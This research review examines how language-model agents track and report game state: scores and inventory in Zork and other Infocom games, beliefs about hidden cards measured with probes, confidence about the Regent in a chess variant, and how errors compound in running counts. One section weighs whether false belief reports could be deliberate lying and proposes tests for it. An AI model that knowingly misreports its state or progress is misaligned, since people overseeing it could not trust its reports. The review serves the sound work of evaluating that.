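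Gerrits prints one stretch of play with the model's reasoning next to its commands. The player is in the studio, below a chimney that leads up to the house, and is carrying too much to climb. The model has already dropped a painting. It now drops a bag and climbs with what it describes as "just the sword and lantern".

In the kitchen, the agent plans to take its treasures to the trophy case and notes that it has "just the sword currently". It walks west to the living room, where the case is, and reasons that it should deposit treasures but first open the trap door "to keep it accessible". It opens the door, then decides to go back down to the studio to fetch the treasures. When it goes down, the trap door crashes shut and someone bars it from above. The agent is in the cellar again and has deposited nothing.

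Most of the model's statements about the game state were right, including that it was in the studio and held no treasures. Its account omitted the lantern between the studio and the kitchen, though it may have been listing only what it had to deposit, which was the sword. The clear error was about the trap door, which shuts behind whoever goes down. The player had used it earlier in the same run, so this was already in the history.

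The plan was the larger problem. The model carried a sword up the chimney instead of something that belonged in the case, and Gerrits notes that it did not correct this in the following moves. The trip achieved nothing, but someone who checked the model's statements one by one would still give it a high accuracy score.

Gerrits is less convincing about the maze, a group of rooms that the game describes as "twisty little passages, all alike". Claude considered dropping objects to mark its path, which Gerrits calls redundant because the model could retrace its steps from the chat history. But passages in Zork bend, and the advanced prompt warns that going south may not undo a move north. Since the rooms look identical, a dropped object is one of the few ways to tell them apart. Claude's mistake was using its lantern as a marker in one run, which left it without a light when it later walked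 into a dark area.

### Why the score is a poor guide to progress

Gerrits used the score to measure how far the models had got. According to Aiken, Zork gives points for finding treasures, putting them in the case, getting to hard-to-reach places and solving puzzles. This makes the score a fair measure of what the player has achieved so far, but a player can be close to the maximum and unable to finish. Affine Layer reports that GPT-5.4-pro, in a run added in April 2026, got almost to the end of the game but could not finish because it had died earlier. Dying seems to cost 10 points, and the last stage opens only to a player with the full score, so a player could have 340 of 350 points (97%) and be unable to win.

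A flat score is also weak evidence of being stuck. A perfect game of Zork takes 228 moves. Picking up and depositing all 20 treasures takes at most 40 of them, and even counting the moves that earn points for places and puzzles, most moves earn nothing. An agent that typed SCORE every ten moves and quit the first time the score hadn't changed would abandon games that were going well.

The problem is worse in some other games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 adventures by Infocom, which published Zork. They argue that Infocom's points often reward exploration or encourage replay rather than track the main story. The Witness, a detective game, has as many as 30 endings, and players can finish both it and Moonmist without the maximum score.

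*TextQuests* therefore uses checkpoints, which are puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish. If $c_t$ is the number of checkpoints completed at step $t$ and $C$ is the number in the game, the progress for a run is

$$P = 100 \times \max_t \frac{c_t}{C}$$

and the benchmark reports the average over the 25 games. The maximum matters because an agent can return to any earlier step with a "restore" command, which undoes what it has achieved since.

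The agent receives the game's replies and a prompt stating the maximum score, but it never sees the checkpoints. The obvious way for it to estimate its progress is to divide its current score by the maximum. In Moonmist, that could give a wrong answer even if the agent read both numbers correctly, so a false claim of progress doesn't prove that an agent misread its score.

Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* describes a cheaper measure that works similarly. The author listed early achievements for each game and matched each one to a phrase the game prints when the player reaches it. In 9:05, a short game about a man who wakes up late for work, the phrase "green LED lights" shows that the player has used a card in a slot. The model doesn't see the list, and a script counts the matches. The percentage of achievements reached can be used to compare models, but it doesn't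 show how much of a game remains, because the achievements are concentrated near the start.

Single runs are unreliable even for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash played each of seven games six times, and its result in one of them, So Far, ranged from 0% to 71%. Affine Layer ran each model only once.

### How far the models got, and whether they noticed

Each *TextQuests* run lasted up to 500 steps, with the full history in the context. Phan and colleagues ran every model once with Infocom's official hint booklets and once without.

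| Model | Progress without hints | Games finished | Progress with hints | Games finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 0 of 25 | 70.0% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 0 of 25 | 68.0% | 4 of 25 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 0 of 25 | 61.4% | 3 of 25 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 0 of 25 | 60.4% | 3 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 0 of 25 | 60.6% | 3 of 25 |

These figures are from August 2025, and all five models are now old. Newer results are on the leaderboard at the Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* site. Models have since improved at text adventures. One sign is GPT-5.4-pro's run on Zork I with a guide. Another is a private test described in an August 2026 post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. The test has ten rooms, three keys and a rotating room worked by a crank. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to solve it, four months after the author built it.

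In the 2025 runs, Phan and colleagues also let several models continue to 800 steps. Without hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8% at step 500 to 41.2% at step 800, about a seventh of its earlier pace. Some slowing is natural because later puzzles tend to be harder, but an agent that had noticed it could have gone back to an earlier step and tried something else.

The agents sometimes used the restore command to return to an earlier point in the game. Phan and colleagues compared runs with and without the command and found that it made a difference of more than 10% to progress after 500 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for Grok 3 Mini. To gain from restoring, an agent has to recognise that a line of play has failed and choose a sensible point to return to. This counts against the view that models cannot tell when they are stuck, although some restores may have followed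 a death, which is easy to notice.

### False memories of earlier moves

Phan and colleagues, unlike Gerrits, asked for a short written explanation with every command, which the harness kept in the context. They found that as the context grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, models often "remembered" things that had not happened, such as picking up an object. Models also became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new plans.

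In one example from Zork I, the player had dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room, and the models recalled dropping it in the Studio. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then could not get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up. In both cases the models failed to find or use information that was in the context.

The restore command may have caused some of these false memories. Suppose an agent takes a lamp at step 30 and then restores the game to step 20. The lamp is back where it was, but the history still contains the command and the reply "Taken". If the agent overlooks the restore, it will treat the lamp as still in its inventory. Phan and colleagues give examples but no error rate, so it is impossible to tell how common false memories were or how many followed a restore. Measuring the effect of outdated facts requires controlled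 experiments, which this report discusses with the evidence on running counts.

An agent can also lose track of an item it is carrying. When Claude 4 Opus played 9:05 for Entropic Thoughts, it had its wallet but acted as if it had left it behind. It could have checked by typing "inventory", which takes one turn, but it got back into the car to fetch the wallet. This wasted enough of its 40 turns that it finished behind the cheaper Claude 4 Sonnet, with 73% of the achievements against 80%.

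### Asking the model directly

Examples like these turn up in logs by chance, so a better test would stop the game and question the model. Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with an early version of ChatGPT in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* They gave it the first 70 steps of a correct Zork I walkthrough, then asked where certain moves would lead. It answered 42.5% of the questions correctly. It got 75% right on single moves that had appeared in the walkthrough, but only 29% on the same moves in reverse, a weakness similar to the one on the cliff in Wishbringer. Some of the reversed questions may have been unfair, because Zork's passages bend and the opposite direction doesn't always lead back. The researchers also asked after each step what the next goal should be, and judged only 17 of 70 answers to be good. The model tended to name the next action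 instead of a goal, and sometimes proposed going back to a place it had just left.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, came closer to testing whether a model can report the score. They gave GPT-4 the complete state of a small text game and an action, and asked it for the resulting score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won. GPT-4 was right 92.1% of the time with rules that a language model had written from the game's code, 81.8% with rules written by a human expert and 61.5% with no rules. It had to calculate the score rather than read it, so the drop without rules mostly reflects how hard it is to know what earns points when nobody has explained it. Most agents in a new game also don't know what earns points until the game announces one.

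*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what an agent knows after its own play. Agents carried out 224 tasks in 30 *TextWorld* games, then answered 1,967 questions about where objects were, how rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were locked or open. A program marked the answers against the game's data. If an agent had never had a chance to learn a fact, for example because it had not entered the kitchen, the correct response was that the question could not be answered.

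Agents with their full history in the context got 63% to 68% of the location questions right, but only 28% to 44% of the questions about whether something was locked or open. Liu and colleagues also tested three models with each of three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information from past play. Accuracy on location questions fell in all nine combinations, by 1 to 8 percentage points. They attribute this to summaries losing the small details that such questions depend on.

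GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks, 69%, but had the lowest quiz score of the four models with full history, 50%, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest, 34%, and had the highest quiz score, 59%. Liu and colleagues conclude that doing is different from knowing. The marking rule may partly explain the pattern. An agent that sees less of the game faces more questions whose correct answer is "cannot be answered", and a model inclined to give that answer would do well without knowing much. The published scores combine these questions with those the agent had the evidence to answer.

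| Experiment | What the model had | What it had to state | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 70 steps of a walkthrough | Where a move leads | 42.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | The full game state and an action | Score, game over, game won | 61.5% to 92.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The history of its own play | Where an object is | 63% to 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | The history of its own play | Whether something is locked or open | 28% to 44% |

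No published study has run the simplest test, which is to ask an agent for its score or inventory during play, while the answer is on the screen, and count how often it is wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents had their inventory and score in the prompt as they played, but none of the questions asked for either. Adding those questions would take little work. Until someone does, nobody will know how often agents misread a displayed score in a text adventure, or how often they overstate their progress because they misread the score rather than because they drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading.

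## Games with hidden information: what models encode and what they say

A text adventure shows the score, so a model's report of it is either right or wrong. In poker, the opponent's card is hidden, and a player who reasons perfectly may still name the wrong one. A fair test compares a report about the hidden card with what the model could have inferred from the evidence. Some researchers also compare the report with what they can read from the model's internal activity.

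### The correct belief about a hidden card

Take a deck of three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. The agent holds the queen, so the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The opponent then bets. Suppose this opponent bets 90% of the time with a king and 30% of the time with a jack. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the bet by the ratio of these two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet})}{P(\text{jack} \mid \text{bet})} = \frac{P(\text{bet} \mid \text{king})}{P(\text{bet} \mid \text{jack})} \times \frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{jack})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 3$$

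If the odds are 3 to 1 against an opponent holding a jack, the probability that the opponent holds another card is 75%. An agent that reports 75% is right even if the opponent turns over a jack, which will happen in a quarter of such hands. Researchers therefore either compare the report with the correct probability or collect many reports and check how often the predicted outcomes occur.

The 75% depends on how the opponent plays. An opponent who bets with every card reveals nothing by betting, and the correct belief stays at 50%. Calculating a correct belief therefore requires assuming a strategy for the opponent.

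### Probes and verbal answers

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models encode better beliefs than they report. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B because a probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't provide for their closed models.

| Game | What the model sees | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
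| Repeated games with two actions, A and B | The payoffs and up to 30 rounds of moves | How often the opponent plays A |
| The same games before the first round | The payoffs only | The Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving alone |
| Generalized Kuhn Poker, with three players and 20 cards | Its own card and the betting | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon, with four players | One-word clues about a secret word | Which player, the "chameleon", doesn't know the word |
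| The Chameleon, played as the chameleon | The clues and a list of possible words | The secret word |

To train a probe, the researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the model at the end of the prompt, just before it chose a move. The probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each recorded number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers adjusted the weights until the sums predicted the hidden fact, then tested the probe on games not used in training. To get the verbal answer, they added a question about the hidden fact to the end of the same prompt and told the model to reply with only the answer.

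The probe was more accurate than the verbal answer in four of the five comparisons. It also beat two baselines, random guessing and always naming the most common value. The verbal answers were sometimes barely better than the second baseline, and for the Nash equilibrium they were worse. Sobotka and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give them as numbers in the text.

The secret word was the exception, with the verbal answer more accurate than the internal reading. The researchers had no trained probe for this task and instead compared the model's activity with its own internal representation of each candidate word. This was the only comparison in which the internal reading involved no training, so training may account for some of its advantage in the other tasks.

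An older experiment with factual questions suggests that much of the gap between probes and direct answers could come from the probes' training. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe's advantage ranged from 0.7 percentage points on one set of questions (62.5% against 61.8%) to 20.6 on another (71.0% against 50.4%). The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the direct answers had used none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the three sets and lost by 1.7 on the other. Sobotka and colleagues did no such training for verbal answers.

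They did run a control for a related problem, that a probe might work out the hidden fact itself from moves the model has merely stored. They trained another linear predictor on the raw record of the game, without the model. It estimated how often the opponent plays A almost as well as the probe did, since that only requires counting, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model had formed a belief about this frequency. For the Nash equilibrium, the predictor did no better than chance and the probe did much better, so the model must have done some of the calculation.

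### How belief accuracy falls

Beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. In one set of games, the model had to infer which of two opponent types, both described in the prompt, it faced. In the easiest version, the prompt stated how often each type plays A, so the model only had to compare those figures with the history. The larger models were more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies first. Accuracy then levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

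Even a perfect reasoner would misidentify some opponents when the two strategies are similar or the history is short, so not all of the shortfall from 100% is the model's error. But the decline is probably real, because a more flexible, nonlinear probe and the verbal answers both showed the same pattern.

The models' beliefs also responded less well to evidence as a game went on. In the card example, the bet should multiply the odds by 3, whatever the prior odds. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correct multiplier for each new observation and correlated it, on a logarithmic scale, with the change in the model's belief. For beliefs read by the probe, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games and by the third turn of the other two. In the two-action games, early changes in belief were about the right size, but later ones were too small.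 In the poker and Chameleon games, the "correct" multiplier came from the models' own probabilities of making each move, so the test there measures consistency more than accuracy.

The researchers could test newer closed models only on their verbal answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, were much more accurate in almost every game. Both did better on the version with red and blue rounds than on the easiest version, the opposite of the open models. Their response to new evidence still weakened over a game, but more slowly. The large gap between probe and report may therefore occur mainly in models that have to answer immediately.

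### Between belief and action

An accurate belief is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it, so Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models' beliefs affected their moves. They altered a model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a particular belief, then checked whether its choice of moves shifted towards the choice it makes when that belief is true. In the two-action games, the choice shifted this way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to chance.

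Some of the models' choices depended on the name of the action. When the best move given the probed belief was called "A", Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best move was called "B", the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first in the prompt did not change this, so the preference was for the letter rather than for the first option listed. Stating the probed belief in the prompt, a simple form of explicit belief state, reduced the preference but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

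GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better in the simplest games. Always choosing the best move given its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, compared with 28.1% of games with three.

This kind of failure also happens when nothing is hidden. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b on a small grid where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid at every step. The paper describes three examples in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These examples show that a model can report the game state correctly and still move badly, but three chosen examples don't show how often this happens.

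### What a probe can establish

A probe that works on new games shows that a linear calculation can recover the fact from the model's activity, but not that the model uses the fact. Liu, Casper and colleagues make this point and add that a model may use information that a probe fails to find.

The grid experiment shows the converse. The prompt included the agent's position, yet a probe reading the model's activity before it began to reason identified the exact cell in only 34.8% of test cases and was within one step in 95.5%. After the model had reasoned, these figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%, but its actions became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences. Okcu and colleagues measured this by the value lost by not choosing the best action under the estimated belief, which fell from 0.467 to 0.268. By the end of its reasoning, the model had probably selected an action and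 no longer needed to represent the exact cell in a form the probe could read. Its more consistent actions suggest that the drop in probe accuracy did not reflect a poorer understanding of its position.

A model can also play well without a readable belief about its opponent. When Sobotka and colleagues gave the models the payoffs for both types of opponent, Llama chose the best move 94% of the time in the hardest version, where the opponent's type was least readable. It may have worked directly from the moves and payoffs without identifying the type.

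Altering a model's internal activity is a better test of whether the model uses the information encoded there than reading the activity with a probe, but a weak effect is hard to interpret. The model may be bad at turning its belief into action, or the probe may have found only part of a larger representation that guides the choice. Sobotka and colleagues accept that their experiment does not show where the failure occurs, but they argue that the information was available to the model when it chose and that the model did not fully use it.

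### Confidence at the moment of capture

Checking whether a stated belief is true does not require probes. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested the truth of stated beliefs with a chess variant. Each player has a "Regent", at first the king, and capturing the opponent's Regent wins the game at once. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly make another piece the Regent, and may do so again after 15 more moves.

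On every turn, the model gave its move and its belief in the same reply. The belief was a short list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each and the remaining probability assigned to all other pieces. The game's log recorded the Regent's actual square. The opponent was a fixed program that did not react to the model's beliefs.

The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games. Joshi counted the captures in which the model had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. In the first batch of games, none of the 22 pieces captured this way was the Regent. In a replication planned in advance, 1 of 40 was. A calibrated agent would have been right about at least 31 of the 62, on average.

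| Model and output limit | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 4,096 tokens | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, 4,096 tokens | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 4,096 tokens | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 16,384 tokens | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
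| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 4,096 tokens | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview did somewhat better with four times as much room to deliberate, but there were so few captures that the difference could easily be chance. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is consistent with good calibration. Joshi also notes that a separate benchmark ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models. The figure of 1 in 62 is therefore reliable for Flash-Lite but a poor guide to other models.

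Looking only at captures also affects the figure. The rule that capturing the Regent ends the game can't explain the low rate, even though it means a game can contain many wrong captures but at most one right one. If each confident capture had a 50% chance of success, some games would end at the first and others would include several failures, but over many games half of all such captures would still succeed.

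The more serious bias is in which pieces the model gets to capture. Joshi points out that a piece open to capture is less likely than average to be the Regent, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of the difference. A guess that spreads its probability evenly over the opponent's pieces had a Brier score of 0.0203 on the captures. With 14 pieces left, for example, such a guess gives each piece a probability of about 0.07, so its squared error is 0.005 when the captured piece is not the Regent and 0.86 when it is. An average of 0.0203 means that only about 2% of captured pieces were the Regent, compared with 7% of pieces on the board.

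On that estimate, the confident captures succeeded about as often as captures in general, so the model's high confidence did not indicate a better chance of success. The model had chosen the capture in the same reply, so it could have taken the piece's exposure into account. But its Brier score of 0.1445, about seven times that of the even guess, covers only captures, so it does not measure the accuracy of the model's beliefs over the whole game.

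Scoring every turn removes this bias. Joshi scored every turn from the eighth move on, counting both players' moves, because the rules guarantee that the Regent is still the king until about then. The model still did worse than an even guess, by 0.059 on the Brier score in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. So Flash-Lite was overconfident in general, and far more so when it captured.

None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat the even guess against this opponent. It is therefore fair to criticize the model for not spreading its probabilities widely, but not for failing to find the Regent.

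The captures were also probably not attempts to take the Regent. Among 91 captures where the model had listed at least two candidate squares, the captured piece stood on one of them 26.4% of the time, close to the 29.2% expected by chance. In one game the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the Regent. A record of wins and losses would count that game as a success without showing the error in the model's beliefs.

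### Comparing every decision with a Bayesian player

In small games, researchers can calculate the correct belief at every decision instead of waiting to see which card turns up. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, did this for five games, including two simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. After each move, a separate prompt asked the model for its belief about the hidden state. The researchers compared that belief $\hat{b}$ with the Bayesian belief $\mu$ against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, using the total variation distance:

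$$\text{TVD}(\hat{b}, \mu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |\hat{b}(x) - \mu(x)|$$

The error is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the agent's reported belief match the correct one. In the card example, an agent that reports 50% for each card when the correct belief is 75% and 25% has an error of 0.25.

The models' average errors were between 0.250 and 0.288, slightly better than the error of about 0.34 from always spreading probability evenly. But an agent that kept the game's starting probabilities and ignored everything the opponent did would have done better than the models, with an average error of only 0.17 to 0.23. Some of the models' error came from failing to use known facts rather than from misjudging evidence, because they gave probability to states that were already impossible.

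The models also faced opponents that did not play an equilibrium strategy, including one that always bet. A bet from that opponent carries no information about its hand, so the equilibrium belief is wrong for it. Comparing the models' beliefs with the equilibrium belief is still reasonable in the runs without memory, because the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited. When the models had a record of earlier hands, their beliefs moved further from the equilibrium belief. Their beliefs may have become even less accurate, or the models may have learned something about the opponent they were facing.

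Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each move was a best response to the belief that the model stated. On average, the models gave such moves a probability of 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for random choice. The probabilities were this low partly because the models often played the same move whatever the situation. In the games and pairings where a model's moves mostly responded to the situation, the probability was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

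Only the belief prompt described the opponent, so a model's two replies might have been based on different assumptions about the opponent. The low agreement shows that the replies were inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored a belief it held when it moved. The models were also small, and none could reason at length before answering.

### Lie, failure of access or artefact

Only the experiments with probes can show that a model's report contradicts a belief it encodes. Neither Joshi nor Kingston and colleagues examined the models' internal states, so their results show that reports were false or overconfident, but not whether the models encoded more accurate beliefs.

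A contradiction alone does not show that the model knows the truth and hides it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sensibly requires separate evidence of an attempt to mislead, and Sobotka and colleagues report none. They questioned the model outside the game, so no opponent would see its answers and it would gain nothing from a false one. Players are expected to mislead each other in poker and The Chameleon, but a bluff or a misleading clue is a move in the game, not a self-report. To test for lying, researchers could adapt the *MASK* method and ask the same question twice, once privately and once where a false answer would help the model win.

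The results for GPT2-XL and GPT-J also count against lying as the usual explanation. Liu, Casper and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's answer by how confident each was. If a model were hiding an answer it knew, the probe should be confidently right where the model's answer is confidently wrong. Such cases were common in only one of the three sets of questions, and the probe also made many errors on that set. More often, the probe, the model's answer or both were uncertain. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so this result can't rule out deception by today's models.

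A failure of access means that the model has computed a better belief than it can report. The evidence for this is strongest for the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, which a linear predictor could not recover from the raw record of the game. The opponent's type also became readable only in the later layers of all three models, as one would expect if the models were computing it. Other models gave better reports when they reasoned before answering. This is consistent with a failure of access, but a model that reasons may also be working out the answer afresh from the prompt.

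The probe's advantage may be an artefact of its training. This is the best explanation for its advantage on the opponent's strategy, where simple counting does nearly as well, and the training probably inflates the other gaps too. A fairer comparison would give the verbal answers the same help, for example by using the training games to correct their usual biases before testing them. If the probe were still much more accurate, it would be much harder to doubt that the model encodes information it fails to access when answering.

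## Keeping a running count: how errors compound over an episode

When an agent has to keep its own count, a mistake carries over into its later reports until the agent corrects it. How often those reports are wrong depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how soon it corrects them.

### Mistakes and recovery

Suppose an agent updates its count correctly with probability $p$ at each step, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance of $n$ steps without a mistake is $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$ the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the chance falls below one half at step 69. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is

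$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this number from 69 to 693, so small improvements in per-step accuracy matter a lot in a long game.

This calculation treats a mistake as final, but a player who has lost count can often look in the inventory and start again from the right number. Let $e$ be the chance per step that a correct belief goes wrong, $c$ the chance per step that the agent repairs a wrong one, and $w_t$ the probability that the belief is wrong after step $t$. Then

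$$w_{t+1} = (1-c)\,w_t + e\,(1-w_t)$$

In the long run $w$ settles where as many beliefs go wrong as the agent repairs. This means $e(1-w) = cw$, which gives

$$w = \frac{e}{e+c}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.09$, the belief is wrong 10% of the time. With $c = 0.01$, it is wrong 50% of the time. An agent that starts with a correct belief approaches these values gradually:

| Chance of repair per step | Wrong at step 20 | Wrong at step 100 | Long-run share |
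|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37% in every row, because repair only has an effect after a mistake. Two agents with the same chance of a perfect run can still differ greatly in how often their reports are true, because a wrong belief lasts $1/c$ steps on average. That is 11 steps at $c = 0.09$ and 100 steps at $c = 0.01$.

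These numbers are only an illustration, and real agents don't fit the assumptions behind them. For example, the error rate isn't constant. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Some of that fall may be because later steps were harder.

Mistakes may also not be independent. If the same number of mistakes cluster in fewer runs, more runs are faultless, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives formally. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. The paper concludes that errors must be positively correlated, but a rising error rate is a better explanation, since clustering would make reliability fall more slowly. Independence is sometimes a good approximation.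 In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), $(1-p)^n$ matched how often some models got long additions right, where $p$ is the chance of an error at each of $n$ difficult carries.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls, carrying four numbers from each round to the next. Of the 34 runs on one provider that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct. They contrast this with the 14% that $p^n$ predicts if each call succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.99$. But the formula predicts 62% for $p = 0.9975$, so the result is consistent with independent errors. Another 71 runs on the same provider produced no answer, some of them aborted during development. Seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight of the 64 rounds, which is better evidence against independence.

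The chance of recovering from an error also varies. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to reason before answering recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks, but less often on a test of logical arguments. In a game, an agent can correct itself at every step if the score is on the screen, but it has almost no chance to do so if the count exists only in its notes.

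### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models can keep a running total when they don't have to plan or recall facts from training. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of these words and must look up their values, add them to the total and write the new total.

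The researchers measure task accuracy, the share of runs without any mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model updates its total correctly, even if it started from a wrong one. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31. A model that writes 78 after "alarm" and 47 after "coach" has made one mistake and then one correct update, although both totals are wrong.

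The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which received one word per turn and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking.

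When the models only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers, they were almost perfectly accurate over long runs. When they got the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping the total while also looking up values.

Sinha and colleagues tested why turn accuracy falls by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, so length explains some of the decline. But accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, so length is not the only cause. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. They suggest this happens because the model is trained to continue text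 in the most likely way, so it continues a history full of errors with more errors.

Larger models were better at staying accurate over many turns, but not at resisting self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

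Qwen3-32B's task accuracy counts only runs that are still free of mistakes, so its rapid fall must come from runs making their first mistake, which was more common after the first turn. Self-conditioning cannot cause a run's first mistake, because the model has no earlier mistakes to read. It adds further mistakes to runs that have already gone wrong.

### What reasoning changes

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they were probably adding up the values again from the words in the context. An agent can't do this if the harness has cut the early turns and kept only the agent's notes, because the original evidence is no longer in the context.

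Only some forms of reasoning helped. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps when prompted, but had not been trained to reason this way, still self-conditioned when the researchers put flawed steps in the history. Asking models to check their previous total first helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved with this check and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

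Gemma3 12B did better when it was shown only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it lasted. It can work from so few turns because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. Showing fewer turns reduces new mistakes but doesn't repair an old one, since the model still starts from the wrong total.

In a separate test, researchers gave models all the words in one turn and looked for the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Among these 2025 models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. The test shows how rare new mistakes can be, but it doesn't show how models handle earlier mistakes because it includes no history of previous answers.

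The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. These figures include cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of its own earlier statements. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in these tasks is subjective.

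### Later tests

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used an even simpler count. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time and wrote the number of records so far with each answer. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, probably because adding one to the previous count is easy. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs.

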